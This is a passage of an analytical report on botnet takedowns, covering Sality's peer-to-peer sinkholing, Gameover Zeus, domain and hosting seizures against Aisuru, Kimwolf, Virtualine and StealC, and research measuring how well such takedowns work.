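Several things may explain the difference. Emotet's operators restarted from machines that TrickBot had infected, and Qakbot's operators may not have had such a partner. Qakbot's leader had lost a large part of his savings. And if deceiving a few employees paid well enough, the group had little reason to spend months infecting hundreds of thousands of computers again. The court documents do not show which mattered most.

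The takedown did much less to end the group's business. The 19.8 bitcoin that Gallyamov allegedly received on 17 January 2025 was more than any share the indictment lists from the botnet years, and each bitcoin was worth several times as much by then. Probably almost no machines were still running Qakbot for the group at that point. The number of copies would therefore have been a poor measure of the danger the group still posed to a company it had targeted.

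The botnet's size was still useful to its operators because it gave them a steady supply of infected networks to choose from. Their later method requires research and a conversation for each target. This may well have reduced the number of victims, but two listed payments are too few to tell. If it did, the takedown prevented harm even though the group survived.

The FBI could disconnect the botnet because it held the operators' keys. After that, the group depended mostly on people who could choose a company, deceive an employee and negotiate a share of the ransom. The FBI could not use American warrants to arrest anyone living in Russia, but it used them to seize Gallyamov's money in 2023 and again in 2025.

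## Sality: stopping a botnet with no central server

Police stopped Emotet and Qakbot by taking over a few central servers. Sality was a peer-to-peer botnet with no central servers. It was active from 2003 until 31 August 2026, when the security company CrowdStrike and authorities in four countries cut the infected machines off from their operator. Defenders had used the same kind of technique in 2014 against Gameover Zeus, a peer-to-peer botnet that did far more financial damage.

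### Why seizing servers is not enough

In a peer-to-peer botnet, each infected machine stores the addresses of some other infected machines and gets new instructions from them. The operator passes an instruction to a few machines, and it spreads from there.

If police seize ten of these machines, the rest keep working. Europol said that disrupting parts of such a network does not necessarily bring down the whole, according to The Sofia Globe's *Bulgaria takes part in global operation to disrupt Sality botnet* (2026). Police can't realistically seize all the machines, because they belong to victims in many countries.

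In March 2012, Microsoft took down dozens of botnets built with Zeus, a family of malware that steals bank logins, by seizing the domain names their operators used. Gameover Zeus, a peer-to-peer version about six months old, kept running as before. Researchers at Dell SecureWorks, quoted by Krebs on Security (2014), attributed this to the network's design.

### How defenders can still cut the machines off

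Sinkholing still works against a peer-to-peer botnet because the infected machines have to keep finding one another. People constantly switch off, repair and replace infected computers, so each machine has to refresh its contact list by exchanging contacts with other machines in the network. Defenders who understand the malware well enough can join that exchange and replace the existing contacts with their own servers, so the malware reaches only those servers when it checks for instructions.

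This takes more work than sinkholing a botnet with central servers, because defenders have to change the contacts on each machine separately. Most of Sality's machines were behind firewalls or similar equipment, so CrowdStrike could not contact them directly. According to CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* (2026), the company could isolate those machines only when they next checked in.

Sality's machines shared no server, but they all ran malware that found other machines in the same way. This method was a shared dependency, though a less obvious one than a server. CrowdStrike reports that it worked in 2026 just as it had 20 years earlier, so defenders had plenty of time to study it.

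### Twenty-three years of Sality

Sality began as a virus that attached itself to program files and spread when people copied those files between computers. In 2008 the operator began moving to peer-to-peer versions, according to CrowdStrike's *Who is Salty Spider (Sality)?*, and two separate networks were still running in August 2026. The virus also spread through shared folders and removable drives, so the botnet gained new machines without any effort from the operator.

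Sality could only install other programs. Over the years these stole passwords, sent spam, relayed traffic for other people and flooded websites. For the last eight years the main one was EggJagger, which watches a computer's clipboard for a cryptocurrency wallet address and replaces it with one of the operator's. A victim who doesn't check the address before paying sends the money to the operator.

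CrowdStrike estimates that the operator stole at least 12.1 million roubles this way, or about $150,000, which is less than $20,000 a year. The operator seems to have kept much of the cryptocurrency, since the unspent holdings peaked at about 147 million roubles in January 2025. Sality's other programs may have brought in more. Still, the known income would support perhaps one person with few expenses, and CrowdStrike sees the business in roughly the same way.

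Estimates of Sality's size range from thousands to millions:

- Europol reported that the operator had access to up to one million infected machines at the botnet's peak.
- Europol also reported that investigators had linked more than 11 million unique internet addresses to the botnet.
- CrowdStrike counted over 15,000 infected machines at the time of the takedown.

Kapko (2026, *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run*) wrote that Sality had infected more than 11 million devices. However, Europol's figure is for addresses, so the number of machines was probably much lower, as with Emotet.

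By August 2026 Sality had shrunk to about 1.5% of its peak size. Most of the decline must have had causes other than the final operation, such as antivirus software or people replacing old computers. Police had also been removing parts of the infrastructure for years, though how much that contributed is unclear.

### The operation of 31 August 2026

Europol had supported police work against Sality since 2017, helping national forces identify and take down parts of its infrastructure as they appeared in different countries. In the weeks before the final action, the partners coordinated through weekly calls.

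CrowdStrike then sinkholed the botnet. At the same time, the Justice Department, the FBI and the Pentagon inspector general's Defense Criminal Investigative Service seized domains in the United States, and police in Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania acted against others in Europe. Although the botnet had no command server, it relied on ordinary web hosting to deliver programs to infected computers. Without the seizures, those computers could have kept downloading programs while CrowdStrike was still isolating the machines.

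CrowdStrike researcher Tillmann Werner told Reuters that the Sality takeover was the most complex botnet takeover the company had ever conducted, according to The Record's *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted*. CrowdStrike has an interest in describing its own work as difficult. Sality's size was not what made it hard, since CrowdStrike had also helped with Gameover Zeus, which had at least ten times as many infected machines when defenders took it over.

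The legal basis for the sinkholing is less clear than it was for Qakbot, where the FBI published its warrant and affidavit. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* credits CrowdStrike with executing the sinkhole and mentions the domain seizures, but it mentions no court order for the sinkhole itself, though a judge may have approved it. Thousands of victims' computers now contact servers that a private company runs, and the announcement does not explain who oversees those servers or for how long. Lawmakers who want companies to do this kind of work could reasonably ask for the legal basis and the oversight arrangements to be published.

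### Infections that remain

CrowdStrike warned that malware already on victims' computers "remains active and should be removed". A computer with EggJagger may therefore still redirect its owner's payments, so the operator could keep collecting some money without being able to send commands. Shadowserver, which had a similar role after the Qakbot takedown, is working with internet providers and national response teams to find infected machines and alert their owners.

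Copies of malware that survive a takedown can become dangerous again, as happened with Retadup, a worm that spread through USB sticks. In 2019 French police took over its command servers and used them to delete the worm from more than 850,000 infected machines. Copies survived on old USB sticks and on computers without internet access. In 2024 unknown criminals re-registered the domain names of the old servers, so a forgotten USB stick can now bring new malware onto a computer. The Russian security company Kaspersky blocked about 15,000 Retadup attacks between January and September 2026, according to CNews' *Побежденный семь лет назад червь Retadup снова заражает устройства в России* (2026).

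Unlike Retadup, Sality did not depend on domain names for its commands, so nobody could revive it in quite the same way. But Sality also spread through removable drives, where infected files can remain for years. Conficker, another old worm, was still on some machines long after defenders cut it off. Defenders may have to keep Sality's sinkhole running for a long time.

It is unconfirmed whether Sality has stayed down. CrowdStrike called the botnet irrecoverable when it announced the operation, but The Record reported that the operator was unidentified and free, and that it was unclear whether he would try to rebuild. CrowdStrike believes the group is based in Bashkortostan, a Russian region near the Kazakhstan border. Shadowserver's *News & Insights* (2026) lists later sinkhole operations, up to mid-November, but gives no update on Sality. Even ten weeks with no sign of the botnet would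 be weak evidence that it is gone for good, since Emotet's operators took almost ten months to return.

### Gameover Zeus and Operation Tovar

Gameover Zeus emerged in September 2011. Its operators used stolen bank logins to send victims' money to accounts abroad, and the FBI blamed it for more than $100 million in losses. It also spread Cryptolocker, ransomware that had infected more than 234,000 computers by April 2014.

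The action against it was called Operation Tovar. Defenders took over the botnet on Friday 30 May 2014, according to Shadowserver (2014), and announced it the following Monday. They combined several measures, which the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Leads Multi-National Action Against “Gameover Zeus” Botnet and “Cryptolocker” Ransomware* sets out:

- A grand jury in Pittsburgh charged Evgeniy Bogachev, a 30-year-old from Anapa in Russia, with 14 counts including computer hacking, bank fraud and money laundering.
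- A federal court in the same city issued civil and criminal orders that allowed the FBI to redirect the infected machines to substitute servers.
- Police in several countries seized Cryptolocker's command servers in a separate action.
- Companies and national response teams helped victims to remove the malware.

The court order let the FBI collect the addresses of infected machines and pass them on for clean-up. The Justice Department stressed that the FBI had not read the contents of anyone's computer. Unlike the Qakbot operation nine years later, this one did not delete the malware from victims' computers.

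| | Gameover Zeus | Sality |
|---|---|---|
| First seen | September 2011 | 2003, peer-to-peer from 2008 |
| Takeover | 30 May 2014 | 31 August 2026 |
| Estimated size at its height | 500,000 to 1 million machines | Up to 1 million machines |
| Machines around the takeover | About 200,000 in June 2014 | Over 15,000 |
| Known losses | More than $100 million | At least $150,000, from EggJagger alone |
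| Countries taking part | 12 | 4 |
| Operator | Charged | Not publicly identified |

At least 15 companies and other organisations helped with Operation Tovar in 2014, including Microsoft, Symantec and Shadowserver. CrowdStrike and Dell SecureWorks gave the main technical assistance. Only CrowdStrike and Shadowserver were named as participants in the 2026 Sality operation, though CrowdStrike also thanked unnamed partners. The Sality operation relied mainly on the sinkhole, whereas in 2014 the American government also had court orders and a case centred on a named defendant.

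The preparation for Gameover Zeus must have been shorter than for Sality, because the botnet was less than three years old when defenders took it over, whereas Europol had been working on Sality for nine years. That gap is weak evidence of how difficult the two jobs were, because police probably had more urgent work than Sality, which earned under $20,000 a year. The effort they spread over nine years might have fitted into one or two.

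The sinkhole worked in the first weeks. In July 2014, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Provides Update on Gameover Zeus and Cryptolocker Disruption* reported that all or nearly all of the active machines were communicating only with the substitute server. Cryptolocker could no longer encrypt newly infected computers. Removing the malware was slower. CRN's *DOJ: Cryptolocker Trojan Is Now Out Of Commission* gives 200,407 infected machines in June and 137,863 on 7 July, a fall of 31%. The criminals could no longer use the malware on the machines that were still infected.

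Security researchers reported the same month that the gang had begun distributing new malware. Bogachev was out of reach in Russia. Krebs on Security reported that in February 2015 the FBI offered $3 million for information leading to his arrest. The United States imposed sanctions on him in December 2016. *Manhunt for the Creator of a Malware 'Masterpiece'* (Gidman, 2017) described him as still at large in March 2017. The takedown cut him off from his botnet and victims, but he remained free and presumably still had his skills.

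In 2017, defenders used the same kind of technique to isolate Kelihos, another peer-to-peer botnet, but in that case the operator was caught. According to CrowdStrike's *Inside the Takedown of ZOMBIE SPIDER and the Kelihos Botnet*, police arrested Pyotr Levashov, who had also run two earlier botnets, Waledac and Storm. He had already replaced his botnet twice and could probably have done so again, so the arrest may have mattered as much as the sinkhole.

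### Delay and a higher price

Decentralisation gave both operators more time. Gameover Zeus survived Microsoft's domain seizures in March 2012 and ran for another 26 months. Nautilus' *The $100 Million Bot Heist* places the botnet's peak in 2012 and 2013, so much of the stealing probably happened during those 26 months. The delay was very expensive for the victims, even though the botnet did not last.

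The peer-to-peer design also made takedowns harder for defenders. Microsoft needed surprise and a legal claim to seize domain names from dozens of ordinary Zeus botnets at once. Taking down the one peer-to-peer version required a dozen countries, two kinds of court order and researchers who could reverse-engineer the malware. Few organisations have people who can do that, and they have to start again with each new family of malware. A defender with limited staff would reasonably go after easier targets first, so some peer-to-peer botnets may survive mainly because they are a low priority.

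Neither network was permanent, and Sality's long life is hard to explain by its structure alone. Qakbot, which depended on a central server, lasted about 15 years before the FBI took it over, and Emotet lasted seven. Gameover Zeus had no central command server and lasted less than three. The comparison is rough with so few cases, but the harm a botnet did, and so how badly police wanted to stop it, seems to have mattered at least as much as its structure.

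Sality's age is therefore weaker evidence that it could resist a takedown than it seems. Europol describes only piecemeal action before 2026, and the first reported attempt to isolate the whole network succeeded. For most of its last eight years, the botnet did little except swap wallet addresses on a shrinking number of computers. Judging it by its peak number of copies or by its age would have overstated the danger it posed in 2026.

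The botnet was still a risk because the operator could give it a new task at any time. On 25 February 2022, the day after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, he used it to flood a Ukrainian web forum where people were discussing the attack on Kharkiv. In September 2023 he used a program compiled seconds before he uploaded it to attack a Russian cryptocurrency exchange, possibly over a personal dispute. David Watson, a director at Shadowserver, called Sality "quite old-school" but warned that its infected machines could still give attackers a way into organisations.

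## StealC and Aisuru: the part of hosting and network companies in 2026

The Sality operation relied on specialists who understood the malware in detail. Police more often need help from ordinary companies, such as the registrar that sold a domain name, the hosting company that rents out a server, or the network operator that carries its traffic. Two takedowns in 2026 depended heavily on such companies. In March, the United States, Canada and Germany disrupted Aisuru, Kimwolf and two other botnets made of hijacked household devices. In June, police and companies took down servers used by StealC, malware that steals passwords, and they had to do it again in November.

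### How a domain seizure works

Two companies usually manage a domain name. The registry keeps the master list for an ending such as .com or .net, and the registrar tells the registry which name servers to list for each name. Name servers give out the address of the machine behind the name, so anyone who can change which name servers are listed can redirect visitors, or infected computers, to a different machine.

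In an American criminal case, a seizure typically goes through these steps:

1. Investigators submit an affidavit arguing that criminals used the domain to commit an offence, and a judge issues a warrant. In the case of LabHost, a service for making fake websites, the U.S. Department of Justice treated four domains as property used for crimes such as computer fraud and identity theft.
2. Officers serve the warrant on the registry or registrar. LabHost had registered its four domains with NameSilo, an American company.
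3. The company replaces the listed name servers with ones the government chooses, and locks the entry so that the customer can't change it back.
4. People who visit the site see a notice, which often names the court and the warrant. A notice has no effect on malware, so defenders usually point a botnet's domains to a sinkhole instead.

Seizing a domain name works even if nobody knows where the server is, but the server keeps running, and its owner can register another name. A warrant also binds only companies within the court's jurisdiction.

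Companies can use civil courts for the same purpose. Shadowserver's *StealC Historical Bot Infection Special Report* (2026) describes how Microsoft and its partners acted against StealC in June, combining civil court orders with notices to service providers, mainly to deal with command domains in the United States. Shadowserver and the Registrar of Last Resort, which takes charge of malicious domains, worked with police to sinkhole domains elsewhere.

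Microsoft sued alleged operators and customers of both StealC and Amadey, a program criminals often used to install StealC. The two came from separate groups but relied on the same infrastructure. According to Help Net Security's *Law enforcement hits StealC and Amadey malware networks* (2026), this overlap let Microsoft's lawyers treat both as a single conspiracy under American racketeering law, when previously they would have pursued each tool separately.

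### What a host or a network operator can do

A hosting company can do more than a registrar because it controls the machine. It can suspend the customer's account, disconnect the server and keep a copy of the disk for police. It generally doesn't need a court order to drop a customer who breaks its terms, but police normally need a legal order to get the disk's contents.

A network operator can block a server without the host's help by null-routing its address, which means the operator's routers discard any traffic sent there. The server stays on, but nobody whose traffic crosses that network can reach it. It may still be reachable by other routes, and the block also cuts off any innocent website that shares the address.

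Lumen, the network company whose research arm tracked Emotet's return, told The Hacker News that it had null-routed nearly 1,000 command servers used by Aisuru and then Kimwolf, but its researcher Ryan English still called Kimwolf "incredibly resilient". Blocking servers one at a time probably made the operators' work harder without stopping them.

### Four botnets of household devices

Aisuru had been active since at least August 2024. Its operators infected internet-connected devices such as routers and cameras and used them to launch distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood a target with traffic until legitimate users can't get through. An attack in November 2025 reached 31.4 terabits per second and lasted 35 seconds. It was nearly six times the size of the biggest attack of 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Authorities disrupt four IoT botnets behind record DDoS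 attacks*.

Kimwolf was a version of Aisuru for Android devices, mostly cheap television boxes. Home routers normally shield such devices from the internet, but Kimwolf's operators reached them through residential proxy services, which rent out household internet connections. They infected more than two million devices. The operators of the JackSkid and Mossad botnets then copied the technique.

In October 2025 Krebs on Security reported that Aisuru's operators were also renting out hundreds of thousands of infected devices to proxy services, which was quieter and more lucrative than launching attacks.

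On 19 March 2026 the Defense Criminal Investigative Service seized domains, virtual servers and other infrastructure in the United States, while Canadian and German police acted against the operators. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* put the combined size of the four botnets at more than three million devices.

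A botnet's size was a poor guide to how often its operators used it. Court documents allege more than 90,000 attack commands from JackSkid and over 25,000 from Kimwolf, although JackSkid averaged only about 150,000 infected devices a day in early March and Kimwolf infected two million in total. The gap in size is smaller than it looks, because JackSkid's figure is a daily average and Kimwolf's is a running total. Size mattered more for the force of a single attack, and Aisuru and Kimwolf held the records for the most powerful attacks.

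The Justice Department thanked 20 companies and other private organisations. It did not spell out what each had contributed, but other accounts fill in part of the picture:

- Lumen, as a network operator, blocked traffic to command servers.
- Akamai, which protects websites against attacks, had been gathering intelligence, monitoring the botnets and helping to disrupt their command servers since late 2025.
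- XLab, a Chinese research team that first documented Kimwolf, supplied identifiers of malware samples, decrypted command-server settings and screenshots of attacks.
- Amazon Web Services, DigitalOcean, Google and Oracle all rent out servers. Their exact part is unclear, but the warrants covered virtual servers, and cloud companies are the ones that can hand those over.
- Okta manages logins and PayPal handles payments, so both hold records that can connect an alias to a person. Paganini (2026), in *Authorities arrest 23-year-old accused of running the Kimwolf botnet*, reports that investigators traced their suspect through internet addresses, account records, financial transactions and messages.

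Canadian police arrested that suspect, Jacob Butler, a 23-year-old from Ottawa, on 20 May, two months after the takedown. He faces charges in Canada and one count of aiding and abetting computer intrusion in the United States, which is seeking his extradition. No court has tried the charges. Before his arrest, Butler said that he had not used the alias since 2021 and that someone was impersonating him.

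### Attacks after March

Very large attacks became more common right after the March takedown, which suggests that the takedown alone did not reduce the threat. Cloudflare, another company that protects websites, blocked 805 attacks above one terabit per second in the second quarter of 2026, more than six times as many as in the first. In the third quarter the number fell to 251.

Cloudflare noted that this fall coincided with the police action earlier in the year, but the timing doesn't fit that explanation well. The first quarter had at most about 134 such attacks, even though all four botnets were running for most of it, so the third quarter still had almost twice as many as the period before the takedown. Butler's arrest in May fits the timing somewhat better, though there is no direct evidence that it caused the fall.

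Smaller attacks also increased. Cloudflare blocked 18.2 million attacks on networks in the third quarter, about three times as many as a year earlier. Other companies see different customers and report different trends:

- In Europe, the security company Link11 counted 42% fewer attacks in the first half of 2026, but Woollacott (2026), in *Attackers are steering their botnets with greater precision and control*, reports that their intensity reached new highs.
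- For Russia, the headline finding of CNews in June was that eliminating Aisuru and Kimwolf had not improved matters.
- In July the network operator Arelion attributed about a third of the attack traffic on its network to Aisuru, according to Tarre (2026), in *Arelion says Aisuru drives one third of DDoS traffic*. If much of that traffic came after March, Aisuru had survived or returned.

New botnets partly explain why the attacks continued. Cloudflare named two, Dysphoria and Evooo1Bot. It also attributed 46.5% of the attack traffic it blocked in August to Mirai-type malware, the same family as all four March botnets. Mirai's code has been public since 2016, so anyone can use it to build a variant.

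The three million infected devices also remained after the March warrants removed command servers, and the Justice Department announced no clean-up of them. Many owners probably never learned that their television box had taken part in an attack. On 2 November, Google and industry partners dismantled another botnet, with more than 1.3 million television boxes that had shipped with malicious software already installed. As with Emotet and its macros, the supply of vulnerable machines may matter more than any particular command server.

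### When the host refuses

Everything the companies did in March depended on their willingness to help. A bulletproof host is unwilling, but it still relies on suppliers for space in a data centre, connections to other networks, and an identifying number that lets those networks find it. Police can approach those suppliers, or seize the host's machines if the machines are in a country that cooperates.

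Virtualine, also known as Omegatech, advertised on criminal forums that customers could use it for nearly any illegal activity. It claimed to exclude child abuse material, but Help Net Security's *FBI seizes Virtualine, bulletproof hosting provider that promised to shield criminals* (2026) reports that it kept a customer's forum online after police in three countries, an American child protection centre and a victim's lawyer began warning it in January 2026 about such material there. In March it started selling a "protection plan" that would move customers to another shell company if police asked about them.

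The FBI seized Virtualine's main domain in late October 2026. At a data centre in Limburg, Dutch police seized dozens of physical servers that Virtualine used to run hundreds of virtual ones. They also obtained data on more than 3,000 customers. According to TechRadar's *FBI leads action to shut down Virtualine bulletproof service*, the data may be of limited use, since most bulletproof hosts don't ask customers who they are. The authorities announced no arrests.

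Within hours, Virtualine published an open letter on a second domain, disputing the allegations and saying it could rebrand and carry on, perhaps within a day. It may have been bluffing, but cybersecurity agencies had warned in 2025 that such hosts can get a new network number in two to five business days.

German police describe Virtualine as shut down. *FBI Seizes Domain of Bulletproof Hosting Provider Virtualine* (Computer Crime Research Center, 2026) reports that TRM Labs, which traces cryptocurrency, considers Virtualine only disrupted, because customers may still be able to reach the servers behind it. The security company Silent Push found that parts of the network still worked but had become very hard to reach from the rest of the internet, which usually means a host is in serious trouble.

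Prosecutors can also charge the people who run such hosts, though this is slow. In December 2024, an American grand jury indicted three Russians and two companies over the bulletproof host Media Land. According to The Record, the indictment lists 44 victims who lost $62 million. The defendants operated from abroad, so, like Qakbot's alleged leader, they may never stand trial.

### StealC and Operation Endgame

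Virtualine hosted a large part of StealC's rebuilt system. Police had already attacked StealC once as part of Operation Endgame, a Europol-coordinated campaign against malware that gives criminals their first way into a computer. Canada's federal police, the RCMP (2025), date the campaign's start to 2022, and police carried out its first large action in May 2024.

The table combines figures from Fortune (2024) with Endgame's own releases, *Global cyber strike disrupts SocGholish, Amadey, and StealC malware networks* and *6.4 million victim datasets secured in international operation against malware networks*.

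| Action | Targets | Servers | Domains | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Several botnets | More than 100 | More than 2,000 | 4 arrests |
| May 2025 | New malware and successors of earlier targets | About 300 | 650 | Arrest warrants for 20 people |
| November 2025 | Rhadamanthys, VenomRAT, Elysium | 1,025 | – | 1 arrest |
| June 2026 | SocGholish, Amadey, StealC | 326 | 142 | €41 million in cryptocurrency frozen |
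| November 2026 | Gootloader, CastleRAT, StealC | 235 | 257 | No arrests reported |

German police count 17 malware variants neutralised, 47 arrest warrants and more than €270 million seized or frozen since 2024, according to Presse Augsburg. The campaign had seized only €21.2 million by May 2025, so most of the money was seized or frozen after that, and the authorities may never be able to keep the frozen part. The number of variants is harder to interpret because it presumably includes StealC, which was working again within months of the June action.

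StealC's developers sold customers an installer, and each customer ran a separate command server. CyberInsider reports that the security company ESET found 73 groups of StealC servers belonging to different customers, with no common system behind them. Police who seized one customer's servers would have left the other 72 groups working.

However, the customers all used the same software. Researchers at IBM and the security company Proofpoint found a flaw in the control panel supplied with StealC, and the June operation exploited it. The customers had separate servers but all depended on that panel, much as the machines in the Sality botnet all depended on the same method of finding other machines.

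In the June action, which ran from the 15th to the 19th, Microsoft disrupted more than 200 command servers and cut criminals off from over 18,000 infected computers. It had linked StealC and Amadey to more than 140,000 infected computers in the first two weeks of May, so the 18,000 were perhaps an eighth of that number. Dutch police data covering the previous year included about 385,000 devices from which StealC had stolen information.

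With this kind of malware, cutting off the computer only partly solves the problem. A stolen password still works after the criminal loses access to the computer, and police who recover a copy can't delete the copies already sold. Victims have to change their passwords, so warning them achieves much of what clean-up achieves with other botnets.

### What the five months measure

Police struck StealC again between 9 and 11 November and took down 102 of its servers. They also seized 257 domains, but these all belonged to Gootloader and CastleRAT, so the recorded action against StealC involved only servers. German police said that the operators had adapted their infrastructure and put it back into service, and that investigators had then mapped the new version.

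The two StealC actions were 143 days apart, so the operators took at most that long to rebuild. They probably took much less, because they must have had much of the new system running before police could map it. Part of it was at Virtualine by late October. TRM also found regular payments from StealC to Virtualine during 2026, according to TecnoAndroid's *Virtualine, l’FBI sequestra il dominio del bulletproof hosting*. If some of those payments came before June, part of the old system may have survived.

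The rebuilt StealC may also have been nearly as large as the old one. ESET counted almost 200 active servers for StealC and Amadey together in June. If those servers were divided in the same proportion as the customer groups, about 115 belonged to StealC, and the 102 taken in November would be nearly 90% of that. This estimate is rough because some customers probably ran more servers than others, and it is unclear whether the 102 include machines already seized from Virtualine.

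Emotet took almost ten months to return and came back much smaller. StealC had less to rebuild, because it could earn money without a large stock of infected computers. A StealC customer needed a working server and a way to reach new victims, and could sell or use each victim's passwords soon after stealing them.

### One action or several

Repeated takedowns can be worthwhile even if none of them lasts. If StealC needs three months to recover and police disrupt it every five months, its customers have normal service for two months in every five, or 40% of the time. A single takedown would disrupt their service for only three months. Repeated takedowns achieve less if the operators learn to rebuild faster or if police don't have enough staff to keep coming back.

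Each round can also help with the next. In a database seized during Endgame, police found customers of Smokeloader, another botnet in the campaign, and they detained or questioned five people. But some of Endgame's targets have returned. The May 2025 action partly targeted successors to the groups hit a year earlier, and TechRadar's *Operation Endgame 3.0 push takes down more cybercrime servers, disrupting criminal gangs* noted that DanaBot, an earlier target, had resurfaced.

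The March action against Aisuru is an imperfect example of a one-off, because Lumen had been blocking servers for months beforehand and an arrest followed. Attack volumes also reflect every DDoS botnet in the market, so their rise in the spring doesn't show that Aisuru or Kimwolf came back. Police do know that the same StealC service returned. A weekly count of its working servers since June would have shown how quickly, and police and the companies that track StealC could publish one after the November action.

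Such a count would also help show whether StealC suffered more from losing Virtualine than from losing its servers in June. TRM estimates that Virtualine received close to a fifth of the criminal money paid to the bulletproof hosts it tracked in 2026. Otherwise unrelated operations all depend on a host with that many criminal customers. If the host is lost, its customers can move to another, but they all have to move at once. Dutch police are already following up on the 3,000 customers whose data they hold.

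## What measurements of takedowns show

Police usually announce a takedown within days and list what they seized. A few groups of researchers have later measured what changed, using records of internet traffic, malware downloads or attacks. Their results are mostly less favorable than the announcements, and some takedowns look like a success on one measure and a failure on another.

### Domains that defenders missed

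Nadji, Antonakakis and colleagues (2013), in *Beheading Hydras*, asked whether defenders had seized all the domain names a botnet used. They had records from a large North American internet provider, which showed the names that customers' computers had looked up and the server address behind each one. For each takedown they worked in four steps:

1. They listed the domains named in the court order.
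2. They identified the servers behind those domains in the week before the takedown, and then every other domain that had pointed to the same servers.
3. They discarded very popular websites, and marked the domains that known malware contacted and those that a scoring system rated as probably malicious.
4. They ran the malware in a laboratory and made its usual servers appear unreachable, to see what it tried next.

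They then divided the typical number of daily lookups for the related domains by the number for the seized domains. A ratio of 1 or less meant the takedown had covered that group of domains. A higher ratio meant defenders had probably missed domains that many computers were still looking up.

| Takedown | Ratio for domains that known malware contacted | Ratio for domains rated as probably malicious | Peer-to-peer or similar backup in the malware |
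|---|---|---|---|
| Kelihos, September 2011 | 0.9 | 5.7 | Yes |
| Zeus, March 2012 | 1.0 | 3.9 | No |
| 3322.org, September 2012 | 13.8 | 19.0 | No |

The takedown of 3322.org, a domain with many subdomains, some of them used by the Nitol botnet, had the worst result. Microsoft took control of the whole domain and sinkholed the subdomains it considered malicious. But the domains that known malware contacted drew almost 14 times as many lookups as the sinkholed ones. Microsoft also kept the rest of 3322.org running, so it was now providing a professionally run lookup service for the malicious subdomains it had missed.

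Microsoft could have seized every related domain, but innocent websites often share a server with malicious ones. For 3322.org, seizing them all would have affected up to 21 million more lookups a day. *Still Beheading Hydras* (Nadji, Perdisci and Antonakakis, 2017) later refined this estimate of collateral damage. According to *Marked for Disruption* (Ife, Shen and colleagues, 2021), the 2017 paper also counted the machines in each botnet, examined two more takedowns and discussed the policy questions in more detail. The machine counts matter because a single computer can make many lookups.

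Lookups of the domains seized from Kelihos, a spam botnet, stopped on the day of the takedown, and Nadji and colleagues considered it largely a success. However, the malware could fall back on a peer-to-peer network, which may have helped the operators return with a new version soon afterwards. After defenders attacked Kelihos a second time, a critic writing for CircleID (2012) called the claim that they had taken it down "clearly false", arguing that they had disrupted some campaigns but hardly affected the criminals. Both verdicts can be right, since the first is about domains and the critic was judging the effect on the group that ran the botnet.

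### Judging a botnet before the takedown

Nadji and colleagues also applied their method to 45 botnets active in April 2013, and concluded that defenders could probably disable 42 of them by seizing domain names alone. Of those 42, 25 had no backup and 17 had only a fixed list of spare domains, which defenders could seize along with the main ones. The other three could generate new domain names or switch to a peer-to-peer network. Defenders would have had to work out how those backups functioned before seizing any domains, or the seizures would have achieved little.

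The figure of 42 is an untested prediction, and it may be too optimistic for botnets in general. The list came from Damballa, a security company where one of the researchers worked. It consisted of botnets that Damballa already tracked by their domains, so a botnet that didn't use domains would not have been on it.

Still, researchers can use the laboratory test to estimate part of a botnet's takedown resilience without attacking it. The test shows what the malware will do when its servers disappear, but not how the operators will respond. For example, Emotet's infected machines had no way to escape police control in January 2021, but its operators rebuilt the botnet.

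### What operators did afterwards

Ife and colleagues followed three malware operations from October 2015 to September 2016. They used the antivirus company Symantec's records of 81.5 million downloads by 12 million users, sampled one day a week. For each kind of malware, they counted the downloads, the servers that distributed it, and the countries those servers were in.

Authorities in the United States and Britain sinkholed the servers of Dridex, a trojan that stole banking details, in the autumn of 2015. The number of servers distributing it nevertheless rose until the end of February 2016, then declined. Ife and colleagues suggest that the operators may have been retaliating. They also consider that the sinkhole may have cut off command servers while other servers continued to distribute the malware. The data can't show which explanation is right, partly because they begin in October,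 after police had arrested one operator and sinkholed Dridex once. This leaves no undisturbed period for comparison.

In December 2015, defenders sinkholed Dorkbot, a worm that stole data and installed other malware, and seized some of its servers. Its network activity dropped sharply but briefly. The drop may have been chance, because activity had swung widely before the takedown.

The third operation was Upatre, which mainly installed another banking trojan, Dyre. Police in Moscow arrested members of the Dyre group in November 2015, and Upatre's activity fell over the following six weeks. In April 2016 its operators moved to new domains and began to rely on a file-sharing site instead of email services. They had kept working, but took about five months to change their methods.

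The two operations that lost servers or people shrank at least briefly, and the one that defenders only sinkholed did not. Three cases are weak evidence, but Ife and colleagues cite a larger 2015 study by Edwards and colleagues, which modelled how much spam each internet provider's network sent before and after takedowns. Most takedowns had little effect after six weeks, though the effects of those that included a seizure tended to last longer.

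### Six weeks with fewer attacks

The most detailed measurements are of booters, websites that sell DDoS attacks to anyone for around $20 a month. Many customers are young people who want to disconnect an opponent from an online game. On 14 December 2022, the FBI and its partners seized the domains of 48 booters, about half of those then operating. In May 2023, they seized the domains of 11 booters, including nine whose domains they had already seized in December.

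Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) had unusually good access for *Assessing the Aftermath*. Some of them had monitored and ranked the booters for the police before the seizures, and they hosted the page that visitors saw afterwards. This gave them a reason to want a good result, which makes their fairly sober conclusions more convincing.

They measured attacks with four sets of data covering July 2021 to June 2023. Two came from Hopscotch and AmpPot, networks of decoy machines that look like the badly configured machines attackers misuse. The third came from the security company Netscout, whose customers share alerts, and the fourth from attack totals that booters advertise on their own sites. For each set, they used a statistical model to estimate the expected number of attacks each week from the long-term trend and the season, then tested whether the number after each takedown was lower.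 In this kind of model, a coefficient *b* multiplies the expected number by *e* to the power *b*, so −0.50 means about 39% fewer attacks.

| Data | Weekly attacks before and after 14 December 2022 | Fall below the expected level |
|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch decoys | 45,000 to 25,000 | 39% |
| AmpPot decoys | 80,000 to 40,000 | 43% |
| Netscout alerts, attack types typical of booters | 100,000 to 70,000 | 16% |
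| Booters' own totals | 55 million to 45 million | 13% |

All four falls were statistically significant, and Vu and colleagues put the reduction at 20–40%. The reduction lasted at most about six weeks. In some of the data, attacks then rose above their earlier level, according to *Taking Down Booters*, a summary on the Cambridge researchers' blog, Light Blue Touchpaper. The seizures of May 2023 had no significant effect in any of the four datasets.

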